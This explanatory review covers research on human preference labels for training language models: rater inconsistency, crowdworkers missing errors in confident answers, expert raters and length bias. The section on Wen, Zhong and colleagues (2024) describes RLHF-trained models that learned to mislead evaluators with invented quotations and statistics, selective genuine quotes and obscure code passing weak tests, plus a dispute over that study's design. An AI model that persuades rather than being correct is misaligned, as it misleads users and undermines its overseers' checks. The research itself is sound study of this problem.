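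There is a little evidence on how well people guess what someone else would prefer. For *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of the supposed preferences of 50 famous people, labelled by GPT-4. To check the labels, they asked nine of their friends to predict which answers Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Halle Berry or Ellen DeGeneres would prefer. Each friend had to pass a two-question quiz about the person or read at least the person's Wikipedia page. Eight friends judged ten questions for one person each, and the ninth judged ten for each of two people, giving about 100 judgments in total.

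The friends agreed with GPT-4 78% of the time. The answers in the dataset had similar scores from a general-purpose reward model, so this agreement probably wasn't just a shared preference for better-written answers. But nobody asked celebrities such as Halle Berry which answers they preferred, so the 78% measures only how often two outside observers make the same guess. Both could easily make the same mistake, because they rely on the same public image. Tang and colleagues cite earlier findings that GPT-4 can match a person at guessing somebody else's preferences but is less reliable as a substitute for the person concerned. They also mention that DeGeneres stopped being a vegan after 2020, so a rater who knew her only from older coverage would choose the wrong recipes for her.

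The same problem affects a rater who has to imagine a statin user. She can guess that the user would want to know about a dangerous interaction, but she is less likely to guess correctly whether the user would prefer a short answer.

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) distinguish first-person judgments, made by people who used the system, from third-party judgments, made by people who only look at the results. They treat the difference between quality and preference as a separate distinction. A reader can dislike a kind of story and still think a particular example is well written, whether or not she helped to write it.

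"Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction" reports on 1,015 records of people using four language models for five tasks, including answering questions, solving crosswords and summarising text. Models that did better on standard tests of their output weren't always better to work with, and the model that did worst on those tests sometimes matched or beat the others when people used it. The models date from the GPT-3 era, so their ranking no longer matters, but the mismatch between test results and how well models work with people could well persist.

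Lee and colleagues usually changed several things together, so their results don't cleanly measure the gap between users and outsiders. In the question-answering task, for instance, users rated the system's ease of use, its helpfulness and the fluency of its answers, while accuracy was a third-party measure. If the user ratings and the third-party measure disagree, the reason could be who was judging or what they were judging. A direct comparison would ask both groups the same question about the same answers. The researchers came close to this for summaries, where they measured consistency with the original document from both points of view.

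A label from a stand-in is a poor substitute for a label from an informed user, however well the question describes the user. A stand-in who learns the facts about statins can judge accuracy better, but she can't learn from those facts what another person values.

### Labels that may not report a preference

All of Coyne's roles assume that the rater has a judgment to give. Ghafouri and colleagues think that raters often don't have one. In survey research from the 1960s, people who answered the same political question months apart often gave answers that were barely related. Psychologists and political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. The person has no opinion but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

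Unlike non-attitudes, preferences that people construct on the spot can still carry some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it may be reasonable. The Bradley-Terry model would represent this preference as a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. It would assign the same gap to a rater who chose A that often because of the order in which the answers appeared, but that gap would give the reward model nothing useful to learn.

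To find out how common the problem is, they looked for raters who had scored very similar material more than once. They used PRISM, the conversation dataset described in the previous section, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Both use 100-point scales, and they counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 near-identical pairs were inconsistent (20%), as were 240 of 673 similar pairs in PluriHarms (36%). In a robustness check with a far larger pool of PRISM pairs, about 55% were inconsistent. That pool may include different answers to the same prompt, which a rater could reasonably score differently, so the 20% figure seems safer.

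One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54. Of the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt and answer were identical, the researchers classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences.

It is also unclear how much this matters for preference pairs. A rater's use of a 100-point scale can drift from one day to the next without affecting which of two answers she would pick. If she scores everything 30 points lower one day, her scores will look very unstable, but a reward model trained on her choices between answers won't be affected.

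PluriHarms kept the question to raters the same and compared their scores for prompts that made the same request in different words. In about 17% of these comparisons, the scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. However, only three pairs of prompts counted as equivalent. In two of them, the average score was almost the same for both versions, so most of the variation would cancel out over many raters. The reactor pair had averages of about 80 and 65, and that difference would remain.

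Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect from a random selection of the same person's scores. Raters with lower ratios, whom they call more consistent, scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 points as the threshold for harmful.

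The majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when all five raters came from the more consistent half instead of the whole pool, and on 11 prompts when all five came from the less consistent half. The 18.6% could be 17 prompts out of about 91, or all 28 changes out of about 150. In the second case, using only the more consistent raters changed the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

A more basic problem with calling these raters inconsistent is that a theme contains different prompts, some of which deserve higher scores than others. In the self-harm theme, a rater who gives everything a high score will have a lower ratio than one who distinguishes a request for methods from a request for ways to keep a relative safe. The second rater would also have a lower average score, which is the pattern Ghafouri and colleagues found. Filtering by this ratio might remove careless raters, but it might also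 remove the ones who read the prompts most closely.

Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way improves the resulting reward model. They acknowledge that others might disagree with the one researcher who decided which prompts were equivalent. They also expect many ordinary comparisons, where one answer is clearly better, to reflect stable preferences. Their main concern is with questions of value, such as whether an answer is harmful, appropriate or politically neutral.

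One proposal is to check raters' consistency by showing each of them 5% of the items a second time, which in the proposal's example would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. This would catch people who answer at random, but not a rater who consistently answers a different question from the one the designers had in mind. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both could pass every repeat test. To detect or prevent this, the designers have to ask raters how they understood the question or choose a less ambiguous word.

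"Accurate" leaves less room for interpretation than "helpful", though a rater might still mark down a true answer for being incomplete. Asking about accuracy also makes a rater's inconsistency easier to understand. If she prefers answer A on Monday and answer B on Friday, she may have changed her mind or never had a preference. But if she was asked which answer is more accurate, she was wrong at least once, and the FDA's page can show when.

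## Asking which answer is more accurate

When designers ask which answer is more accurate, they are asking raters to set their tastes aside, and they can check the labels against facts. But raters still need a way to tell which claims are true. In the worked example above, a layperson asked about accuracy picked the polished, wrong statin answer 82% of the time. Experiments with real raters have found a similar preference for confident answers, and suggest that people asked about facts are still partly influenced by their general impression of an answer.

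### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) checked model outputs for errors themselves and compared their findings with the errors that crowdworkers noticed. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and varied the style with instructions that the raters never saw. The four instructions were to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic; to sound authoritative and persuasive; to use short, simple words; and to use long words and technical terms. A baseline set had no style instruction.

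This produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained factual or other types of error. A second group gave overall scores, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. Hosking and colleagues then checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers that the first group and the researchers each marked as factually wrong. It leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers at baseline to 24% under the cautious instruction.

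| Style | Crowdworkers | Authors | Crowdworkers' rate ÷ authors' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowdworkers missed most of the errors in every style, and they did worst on the assertive answers. They found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the authors found nearly the most, and the most in the cautious answers, where the authors found the fewest. If designers turned the crowdworkers' marks into preference pairs, assertive answers would tend to win on accuracy, even though they were wrong about twice as often as cautious ones.

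The figures in the authors' column are less certain than they look because they come from only 300 answers in five styles, which is about 60 per style, and fewer once refusals are excluded. The rates of 12.5% and 24.6% match 6 errors in 48 answers and 14 in 57, a difference that could easily be chance. Hosking and colleagues also concede that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers' figures come from a much larger sample, and crowdworkers generally missed too many errors for sampling chance to explain.

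The instructions asked these raters to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical crowdworker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read the prompt and both answers, look for at least seven types of error and give an overall score.

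An earlier experiment in the same paper tested whether raters could judge accuracy separately from general quality. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant, but there was no reason for them to contain more factual errors, and the instructions told raters to judge factual errors regardless of the request. Crowdworkers still marked these answers as factually wrong more often. They seem to have decided that an answer was bad and then found extra faults in it. A rater who dislikes an answer's layout might do the same, in which case asking about accuracy removes less of the effect of taste than was assumed in the worked example.

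### What an overall score hides

The earlier experiment also tested how well an overall score reflects particular errors. One group marked ten types of error in 900 answers, and a separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the prompt said lowered it much less. Four types had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest.

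The second group may have missed the mistakes because nobody had told them to look anything up, so this result doesn't prove that people care little about facts. Overall scores tracked errors more closely when raters had just finished checking for them. Asking about accuracy first might therefore improve a preference label collected afterwards, but that label would no longer show what the rater would have preferred without the accuracy question.

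### Careful readers and planted errors

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) gave raters a science-fiction story and a summary of it, and asked whether the story supported a highlighted clause in the summary. Raters therefore had everything they needed to check the claim. For a screening test, the researchers planted errors in half the clauses by negating a statement or swapping a name, so guessing would score 50%. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 62%, although all of them had the site's "Master's" qualification and approval ratings of at least 90%. Freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%.

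The freelancers also agreed with each other more than the crowdworkers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the freelancers scored 0.71 and the crowdworkers 0.15.

Both groups had the same question and story, and neither needed outside knowledge. The gap probably comes more from how carefully each group read than from expertise, and differences in pay or motivation could explain much of it.

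A majority vote among crowdworkers would be an expensive solution. If each crowdworker is right 62% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right 68% of the time, and it takes about 27 to match one freelancer. If they tend to err in favour of confident answers, as Hosking and colleagues found, even 27 may not be enough.

Asking smaller questions can make ratings more consistent and reduce the work of collecting them. Krishna and colleagues found that when raters gave each story summary one score out of 100, different raters' scores for the same summary had a standard deviation of 18.5 points. This fell to 6.8 when other raters judged the summary clause by clause and the researchers averaged the results. Part of the improvement comes from averaging many small judgments, which smooths out individual slips. Raters could also judge only half the clauses and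 still rank the summaries in much the same order.

### Whether training on such judgments teaches persuasion

If raters mistake confidence for accuracy, training on their judgments could make an assistant more convincing without making it more correct. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. This hints at such an effect, but they call the evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

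*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea by comparing models before and after training. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to choose one of two answers and argue for it. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with tests that check whether a solution works.

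The QuALITY experiments used two reward models, with one model trained against each. The first reward model had learned from people's judgments of whether an argued answer was correct, which is close to the accuracy question. The second had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For APPS, the reward was automatic and went to programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the raters, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study.

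The researchers then asked people to judge whether the models' outputs were correct. For QuALITY, 35 freelancers could read the passage and had three minutes per question. For APPS, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments than for wrong ones, and they did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

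The table shows how often people accepted a wrong output (the false positive rate), followed by how often they misjudged outputs of any kind.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted | Rise in points | All outputs misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of correctness | 41.0% → 65.1% | 24.1 | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 23.5 | 40.8% → 48.2% |
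| APPS, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 18.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training raised the share of outputs people approved of by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. After training with the reward model that had learned from judgments of correctness, people were wrong more than half the time. Between 71% and 90% of raters got worse, depending on the setting, so the decline wasn't due to a few gullible raters. It wasn't due to laziness either, since raters on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests.

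Wen and colleagues found that, before training, the QuALITY model often contradicted itself or offered evidence that made no sense. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and it was better at inventing quotations and statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters had to rely on tests they wrote themselves. One of its programs passed all four tests that a rater wrote, and the rater was fully confident in it, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

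### A reward model that never saw the story

The QuALITY results are now in dispute. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports, from an examination of the code, that the reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but the argument could not be checked against the passage.

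The model in training had a similar problem. The code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the questions. When they re-ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Before training, the model had already answered B in 88.5% of cases. A model that can't find the answer can still earn reward by guessing and then arguing well for its guess.

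They then repeated the training for the general-preference setting with the full passage available to both the reward model and the model in training. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. (Their appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%.)

Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply included in the forum version of Chandna and colleagues' article. They say they made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate flawed human supervision. In their view the deception was still unintended, because they never prompted the models to deceive people or rewarded them for it. They say they withheld the passage to simulate people who don't have time to check a long article. They defend the shortened passages by saying that popular training software often truncates text, and that companies without the largest computing budgets may face the same problem.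 They accept that where unintended deception begins is debatable.

The point about supervision is reasonable in principle but doesn't fit this experiment well. The people who judged the final outputs had the passage and three minutes to search it, while the reward model didn't have the passage. Wen and colleagues took the idea from earlier experiments in which the human judges didn't have the full text. But as Chandna and colleagues point out, those judges had other help, such as a tool that showed whether a quotation was genuine. The original paper doesn't mention the truncation or explain why the reward model wasn't given the passage.

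The re-run covers only one of the three settings, and not the one whose labels came from judgments of correctness. It also changed more than the information. Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 2 7B, which couldn't read such long inputs, and the model had to reason before answering. A new prompt also changed the question by telling the reward model to decide whether the argument was correct.

Chandna and colleagues tried to separate these causes by keeping the new model and prompts but shortening the passages and withholding them from the reward model again. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, which suggests that most of the improvement came from seeing the full passage. But they define reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that no longer happened. So the missing information can't be the whole reason for the fall in the original experiment,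 although they say in their summary that it is. Their definition also excludes the behaviour that Wen and colleagues reported, where accuracy stays flat while the model's arguments grow more convincing.

The re-run also had no human raters. A model that is right 72% of the time gives people fewer wrong answers to accept, but they may still accept a larger share of those it does give. Measuring that share would require repeating the human study on the new model's mistakes. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and they consider the risk plausible for future models. They object that the set-up probably inflated the effect.

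The APPS result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not re-run the experiment.

### Who needs to see the evidence

The dispute shows that giving the rater enough information isn't sufficient. The table compares what each participant in the QuALITY experiments could see.

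| Participant | Original experiment | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | First 482 tokens of the passage | Whole passage |
| Reward model | Question, options and argument | Whole passage as well |
| People judging the result | Whole passage, for three minutes | None took part |

Better labels alone would not have fixed the original reward models. Like the robot-feeding reward model, whose input didn't show the food, they would have had to predict even perfect labels mainly from the style of the argument and how plausible each option sounded. Similarly, if a pharmacist consults a drug database before choosing answer A in the statin pair, but the reward model is given only the two answers and its training covered little pharmacology, it may learn that short answers with a disclaimer tend to be preferred.

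### Answer keys, test programs and sources

Designers can avoid the noise in raters' checking by using verified labels. In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues replaced the flawed rewards with one given only when the QuALITY answer matched the answer key or the program passed all of its tests. Correctness went up, and false positives rose much less than under the original training. If this experiment used the same shortened passages, some improvement was possible despite them.

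A verified label covers only the part of a response that was checked. On QuALITY, the reward depended only on the chosen option, not on the argument, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and raters often said they were unsure. A model could also earn full reward for a right answer supported by invented evidence. The APPS experiments show that the quality of the check matters too. Programs could be checked automatically with two simple tests or with the full set (34 on average), but training on the two simple tests produced programs that fooled people.

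Somebody also has to create the answer key used to check accuracy. QuALITY's key came from three to five people who read without a time limit, so it still relies on human judgment, though under better conditions. For the statin question, a designer could build a key from the FDA's list of affected drugs. Checking against it would catch answer B's claim about all statins but wouldn't settle how strong a warning answer A should give.

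When there is no answer key, designers can at least give raters a source to check against. Krishna and colleagues tested whether highlighting the sentences relevant to each clause helped raters check it. All the raters had the full story, and some also saw the highlights. Accuracy was 93% without highlights and 92% with them, even when the researchers had picked the sentences by hand. Hand-picked highlights cut the time spent on each of the first five clauses from 116 seconds to 60, but saved almost no time over the whole task.

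The raters explained why in a follow-up survey. Three of the five said highlights alone would not have been enough, and nearly all thought they had to read the whole document first. When a claim was false, there was often no passage to highlight, so they had to search the rest of the text to be sure. False claims therefore take longer to check than true ones, and a rater in a hurry may accept them.

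AI systems could take over some of this work by criticising an answer or writing test cases for it. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on such assistance hadn't tested it against the subtle, misleading errors that raters most need help with.

### What "more accurate" leaves undefined

Perfect checking would still not settle every pair, because "more accurate" can mean several things. Consider three invented answers to the statin question:

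- The first claims that grapefruit juice is safe with all statins, then adds nine true statements about the vitamins in grapefruit.
- The second correctly lists simvastatin, atorvastatin and lovastatin as affected, but wrongly adds rosuvastatin.
- The third says only "Please ask your pharmacist."

If raters count errors, the third answer is the most accurate, with none, and the other two tie with one each. If they use LongEval's measure, the share of claims that are supported, the first scores 90% and the second 75%, while the third has no score because it makes no claims. If they consider what could happen to a patient, the second is much better than the first, because its mistake would only lead someone taking rosuvastatin to skip a glass of juice, while the first answer's mistake could harm someone taking simvastatin.

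Counting errors favours refusals and answers that say little. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious answers in their experiment had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer factual claims. Scoring by the share of true claims creates the opposite problem, because a model can raise its score by padding an answer with facts nobody asked for. Krishna and colleagues treat coverage of the important points as separate from faithfulness to the source, so a summary could omit the story's ending and still get full marks for faithfulness. They also acknowledge that their measure gives every clause equal weight, although some matter more than others.

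Answers can also mislead without saying anything false. "Pravastatin doesn't interact with grapefruit juice" is true, but someone on simvastatin might think they can drink it too. Wen and colleagues found that models supported wrong answers with genuine quotations from a passage. In one story, characters called the Belphins were robots, but the trained model quoted parts of the text to argue that they were an alien race. The rater accepted the argument, writing that it "provides the evidence needed". Checking each quotation against the story wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the problem was what the model had left out.

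A pairwise question also forces a choice when both answers are wrong. Designers can avoid this by asking raters to mark each answer separately, as Hosking and colleagues did, and then dropping pairs in which neither answer is acceptable. This works for clear falsehoods, but it is harder to apply when a mostly correct answer leaves out a warning, because the rater must know which warnings matter and how much a patient needs to be told.

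## Asking domain experts

A pharmacist comparing the two statin answers can judge whether answer B is right without relying on its layout. In the worked example, an expert checks accuracy with less noise, which raises the share of pairs on which the rater picks the more accurate answer from 69% to about 86%. But developers who hire experts usually still ask them which answer is better, so the experts' taste still affects their choices. If the expert likes polish as much as the layperson does, the share falls slightly, to 84%. The drop is much larger on pairs like the statin one, where asking for a preference made the expert far more likely to choose B.

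Those figures are based on the assumption that experts like polish exactly as much as everyone else does. Most of the evidence suggests that experts still care about length and presentation, though some people expect them not to. However, researchers have used the word "expert" for quite different people.

### Planted errors and answers of two lengths

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Six answers were about 100 words long and six about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, three contained planted factual errors, and two contained no planted factual errors but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. Minor factual errors were typically invented names or wrong numbers, while major ones were false claims or bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to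 reduce stress. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited those that didn't fit.

Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged all 5,280 comparisons, which paired every version with every other in both orders. The 20 experts cost more, so they judged a sample of 200. Each expert had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but not necessarily in the subject of the question, so they were educated general readers rather than domain experts.

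The results are Elo ratings, which use the Bradley-Terry formula on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The table shows the ratings when judges picked the better answer or declared a tie.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers, long / short | Experts, long / short |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 / 970 | 1162 / 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 / 1002 | 1137 / 964 |
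| Several minor factual errors | 1032 / 952 | 1024 / 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 / 937 | 892 / 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 / 941 | 1138 / 986 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1015 / 921 | 1108 / 855 |

Crowdworkers rated the long answer full of major errors 55 points above the short correct one. Experts rated the short correct answer 137 points above the long one, which means they would choose it about 69% of the time.

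Asking crowdworkers about accuracy didn't help. In a second round, judges rated accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Based on the crowdworkers' accuracy judgments, short answers with several major errors had a rating of 955 and short correct answers had 963, which means the correct answer would be judged more accurate about 51% of the time. These questions needed no special training, so the crowdworkers probably lacked time or motivation more than knowledge. The interface made them wait only 20 seconds before submitting an answer, while the experts spent about two minutes on each pair.

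The experts also preferred long answers, and on helpfulness their preference seemed stronger than the crowdworkers'. They rated the long correct answer 1208 for helpfulness and the short one 979, a gap that corresponds to the long answer winning 79% of the time. Crowdworkers rated them 1045 and 983, which corresponds to 59%. The pattern was the same for answers with one minor error and for those with language mistakes. In both cases, experts rated the long version higher than the short one by 212 to 255 points, and crowdworkers by 55 to 63.

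Wu and Aji's results don't establish that expertise makes people more fond of length. They defined helpfulness partly by the depth of the answer, which is hard to achieve in 50 words. Crowdworkers also often contradicted each other or declared ties, which kept their ratings close to the starting value of 1000 on everything. Judgments this noisy will produce small gaps between short and long answers even if crowdworkers strongly prefer long ones.

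Comparing the effect of length with the effect of errors avoids the problem of noise, since noise shrinks both. Among the correct answers and those with major errors in the table, halving the length lowered an answer's score by about 105 points with crowdworkers and 97 with experts. Major errors lowered it by about 50 points with crowdworkers and 234 with experts. So length mattered about twice as much as errors to crowdworkers, and less than half as much to experts. This matches the worked example's prediction that experts give more weight to content than crowdworkers do, but about the same weight to length.

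Wu and Aji counted how often judges picked the longer answer on the overall question. Experts showed less length bias than any other group, including two AI judges. This may be partly because experts base more of their choices on errors, and so fewer on length.

Depth doesn't explain the accuracy ratings as easily. Neither the long nor the short correct answer contained factual errors, yet experts rated the long one 1180 for accuracy and the short one 1040. They may have treated more true statements as greater accuracy, or a good overall impression may have raised their accuracy ratings, as Hosking and colleagues found with crowdworkers. Each version appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so a gap of less than 100 points could easily be due to chance. The helpfulness gaps are large and consistent enough to take more seriously.

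### Experts judging questions in their own fields

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, matched raters to subjects. They hired 13 freelancers in seven fields, each with at least a bachelor's degree and work experience in their field. The questions came from two Reddit forums, one where people ask for simple explanations and one where they ask historians. For each question, the expert chose the better of two answers and wrote a paragraph explaining why. Each pair contained a popular human answer and either a GPT-3 answer or a less popular human answer.

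Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) later ran a larger version for a dataset called HaluQuestQA, in which three experts per field compared popular Reddit answers with answers from GPT-4. The table gives both sets of results, with agreement measured from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Dashes mark fields that had only one expert in the GPT-3 experiment.

| Field | Agreement, GPT-3 experiment | Chose GPT-3 over human answer | Agreement, GPT-4 experiment | Chose GPT-4 over human answer |
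|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.52 | 53% | 0.36 | 75% |
| Physics | 0.50 | 65% | 0.01 | 67% |
| Chemistry | – | 50% | 0.20 | 78% |
| Economics | 0.40 | 90% | 0.31 | 86% |
| Law | – | 90% | 0.59 | 84% |
| Technology | – | 60% | 0.53 | 84% |
| History | 0.65 | 24% | 0.52 | 91% |

The agreement figure for a single field means little. In physics, agreement was moderate in one experiment and almost nil in the other, but Sachdeva and colleagues measured it on about 15% of their questions, which is about 14 in physics. Preferences also depend heavily on the alternative. Historians mostly rejected GPT-3 in favour of human answers that averaged 356 words, many from the specialist forum. In the GPT-4 experiment, the model was better, but the human answers, which came from the forum for simple explanations, were also weaker.

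Experts can agree fairly often and still have a low agreement score, because the score discounts agreement expected by chance. If every expert in the GPT-4 experiment had chosen at random, picking the AI answer 81% of the time, any two would have agreed on 69% of pairs. The average agreement score of 0.36 then implies that they agreed on about 80%. Xu and colleagues also found 80% agreement among their own experts.

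Two experts choose different answers about one time in five. Xu and colleagues don't treat this as a failure by either expert, since the two often saw the same strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently. For instance, some disagreed about whether a fuller answer was worth the extra reading.

### The reasons experts gave

Xu and colleagues compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from crowdworkers who had rated answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web and cited sources. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and crowdworkers in 20. Experts based their choice on completeness in 12 explanations and crowdworkers in 6. Crowdworkers chose an answer for being concise or specific more often than experts did.

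One expert rejected an answer about blood clots because it implied that blood thinners break up clots, which they don't. Another preferred an answer that gave two causes of baldness to one that gave a single cause, but pointed out that both left out genetics. A layperson could have counted the causes but would have found it harder to notice that genetics was missing.

Ease of understanding decided more choices than any other factor, and did so equally often in both groups. Pharmacists and historians apparently still care about presentation when they can check the facts. The questions probably contributed to this, since many came from people who had asked for a simple explanation.

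The comparison between the groups is loose because they judged different questions and different AI systems. The crowdworkers also didn't have to explain their judgments, so their comments were about a third as long and had less room to mention accuracy. They had source documents to check against, which may have led them to look for statements the sources supported instead of for missing information.

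Xu and colleagues then tested whether automatic scoring methods could predict the experts' choices. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was right 58% of the time. The best method, a GPT-3 model trained on the WebGPT crowdworkers' preferences, was right 69% of the time, compared with 68% for always choosing the longer answer.

The length rule was much less accurate at predicting the WebGPT crowdworkers' preferences, at 52% when one answer was human and 57% when both came from a model. This is consistent with Wu and Aji's helpfulness ratings and with the finding that crowdworkers valued concise answers. But much of the experts' apparent preference for length could be a preference for completeness. Adding a missing cause of baldness makes an answer longer, as padding does, and the length rule treats both the same. The historians'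 preference for very long human answers also raises the rule's score.

### Errors inside the preferred answer

An overall preference assigns one label to an entire answer, including any parts the expert thought were wrong. For HaluQuestQA, experts also highlighted the faulty passages and explained each one. They marked about 1,800 passages across 698 questions and classified the problems as factual errors, irrelevant material, missing information, unhelpful references or examples, and false assumptions in the question.

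Most of what both humans and GPT-4 wrote was accurate and relevant, but both did badly on completeness and references. Human answers digressed into irrelevant examples, and GPT-4 gave incorrect or invented web links. Experts still preferred GPT-4's answer in 81% of pairs. These preference labels don't record that the invented links were a fault. If GPT-4's answers contain such links more often than human answers do, a reward model could learn to favour them.

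An overall preference can hide factual errors in the same way. In one human answer about why nuclear weapons are difficult to make, an expert marked as false the statement that uranium is fairly rare. The answer also made the sound point that a bomb needs a rare form of uranium. The expert's overall preference, whether for or against the answer, would give both statements the same label.

About 40% of the technology and economics questions were based on a false assumption. One person asked how prisoners become so muscular on terrible food, and the expert objected that not every prison serves terrible food. A pairwise label can't show that both answers accepted the false assumption, because the rater has to choose one of them as better.

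The highlighting has limits too. Sachdeva and colleagues scored accuracy, relevance and completeness by the proportion of sentences without an error, so one dangerous sentence among ten counts the same as one trivial slip. Their experts were all between 22 and 32 and had a degree in the subject, but many probably had little work experience. Even with the errors marked, it isn't clear why the experts preferred GPT-4. The researchers suggest that fluency and persuasiveness played a part, which would mean that surface qualities influenced the experts even though they had just finished looking for faults.

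### MultiPref and agreement between raters

Testing how expert labels affect a reward model would ideally involve having experts and non-experts label the same pairs, training a model on each set of labels and comparing the models. The MultiPref dataset comes close to providing the data for this. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025), it covers 5,323 prompts and 227 crowdworkers, and each pair has four labels from workers with different levels of expertise. Raters also said whether their preference was clear or slight, judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and gave reasons.

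Kaufmann and colleagues used the four labels to measure how strong a preference was. Suppose that all four raters agree on one pair and three out of four agree on another. Let d₁ and d₂ be the reward model's score gaps in favour of the majority's choice on each pair. Their method trains the model to make this product large:

[exp(d₁) / (exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) + 1)] × [exp(d₂) / (exp(d₂) + 1)]

The first factor rewards the model for giving the unanimous pair the larger gap. The second is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability for the less certain pair. With only one pair, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

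Reward models trained this way scored 3 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2, a test on unfamiliar prompts, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Using raters' own statements of how strong their preferences were produced a gain of only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Agreement among several people seems to be a better guide to how much weight to give a label than one person's stated confidence.

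This experiment pooled experts and non-experts, so it doesn't show whether the experts' labels were better. Unanimity doesn't guarantee accuracy either. All four raters might agree because they know the facts, or because they all like a well-formatted page. A much more direct test of the worked example would separate the labels by expertise and check whether experts and non-experts differ more on truthfulness than on helpfulness.

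### What specialists added to HelpSteer3-Preference

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA collected about 40,000 preference pairs for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with different rater requirements for each of four groups. Science and technology (STEM) raters needed a relevant degree, code raters needed experience as software engineers, and multilingual raters had to be fluent in the language. Raters of general prompts needed no particular expertise. More than 6,400 people took part, and they could search the internet to check claims but could not use AI tools.

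Specialists paid more attention to correctness, at least in their written explanations. Words related to correctness appeared in 62% of STEM explanations and 55% of code explanations, compared with 49% for general prompts. But the answers specialists preferred were also longer than the ones they rejected, and this gap was slightly larger for STEM than in the general group and more than twice as large for code. All raters had been instructed to favour the shorter answer slightly when two were otherwise tied.

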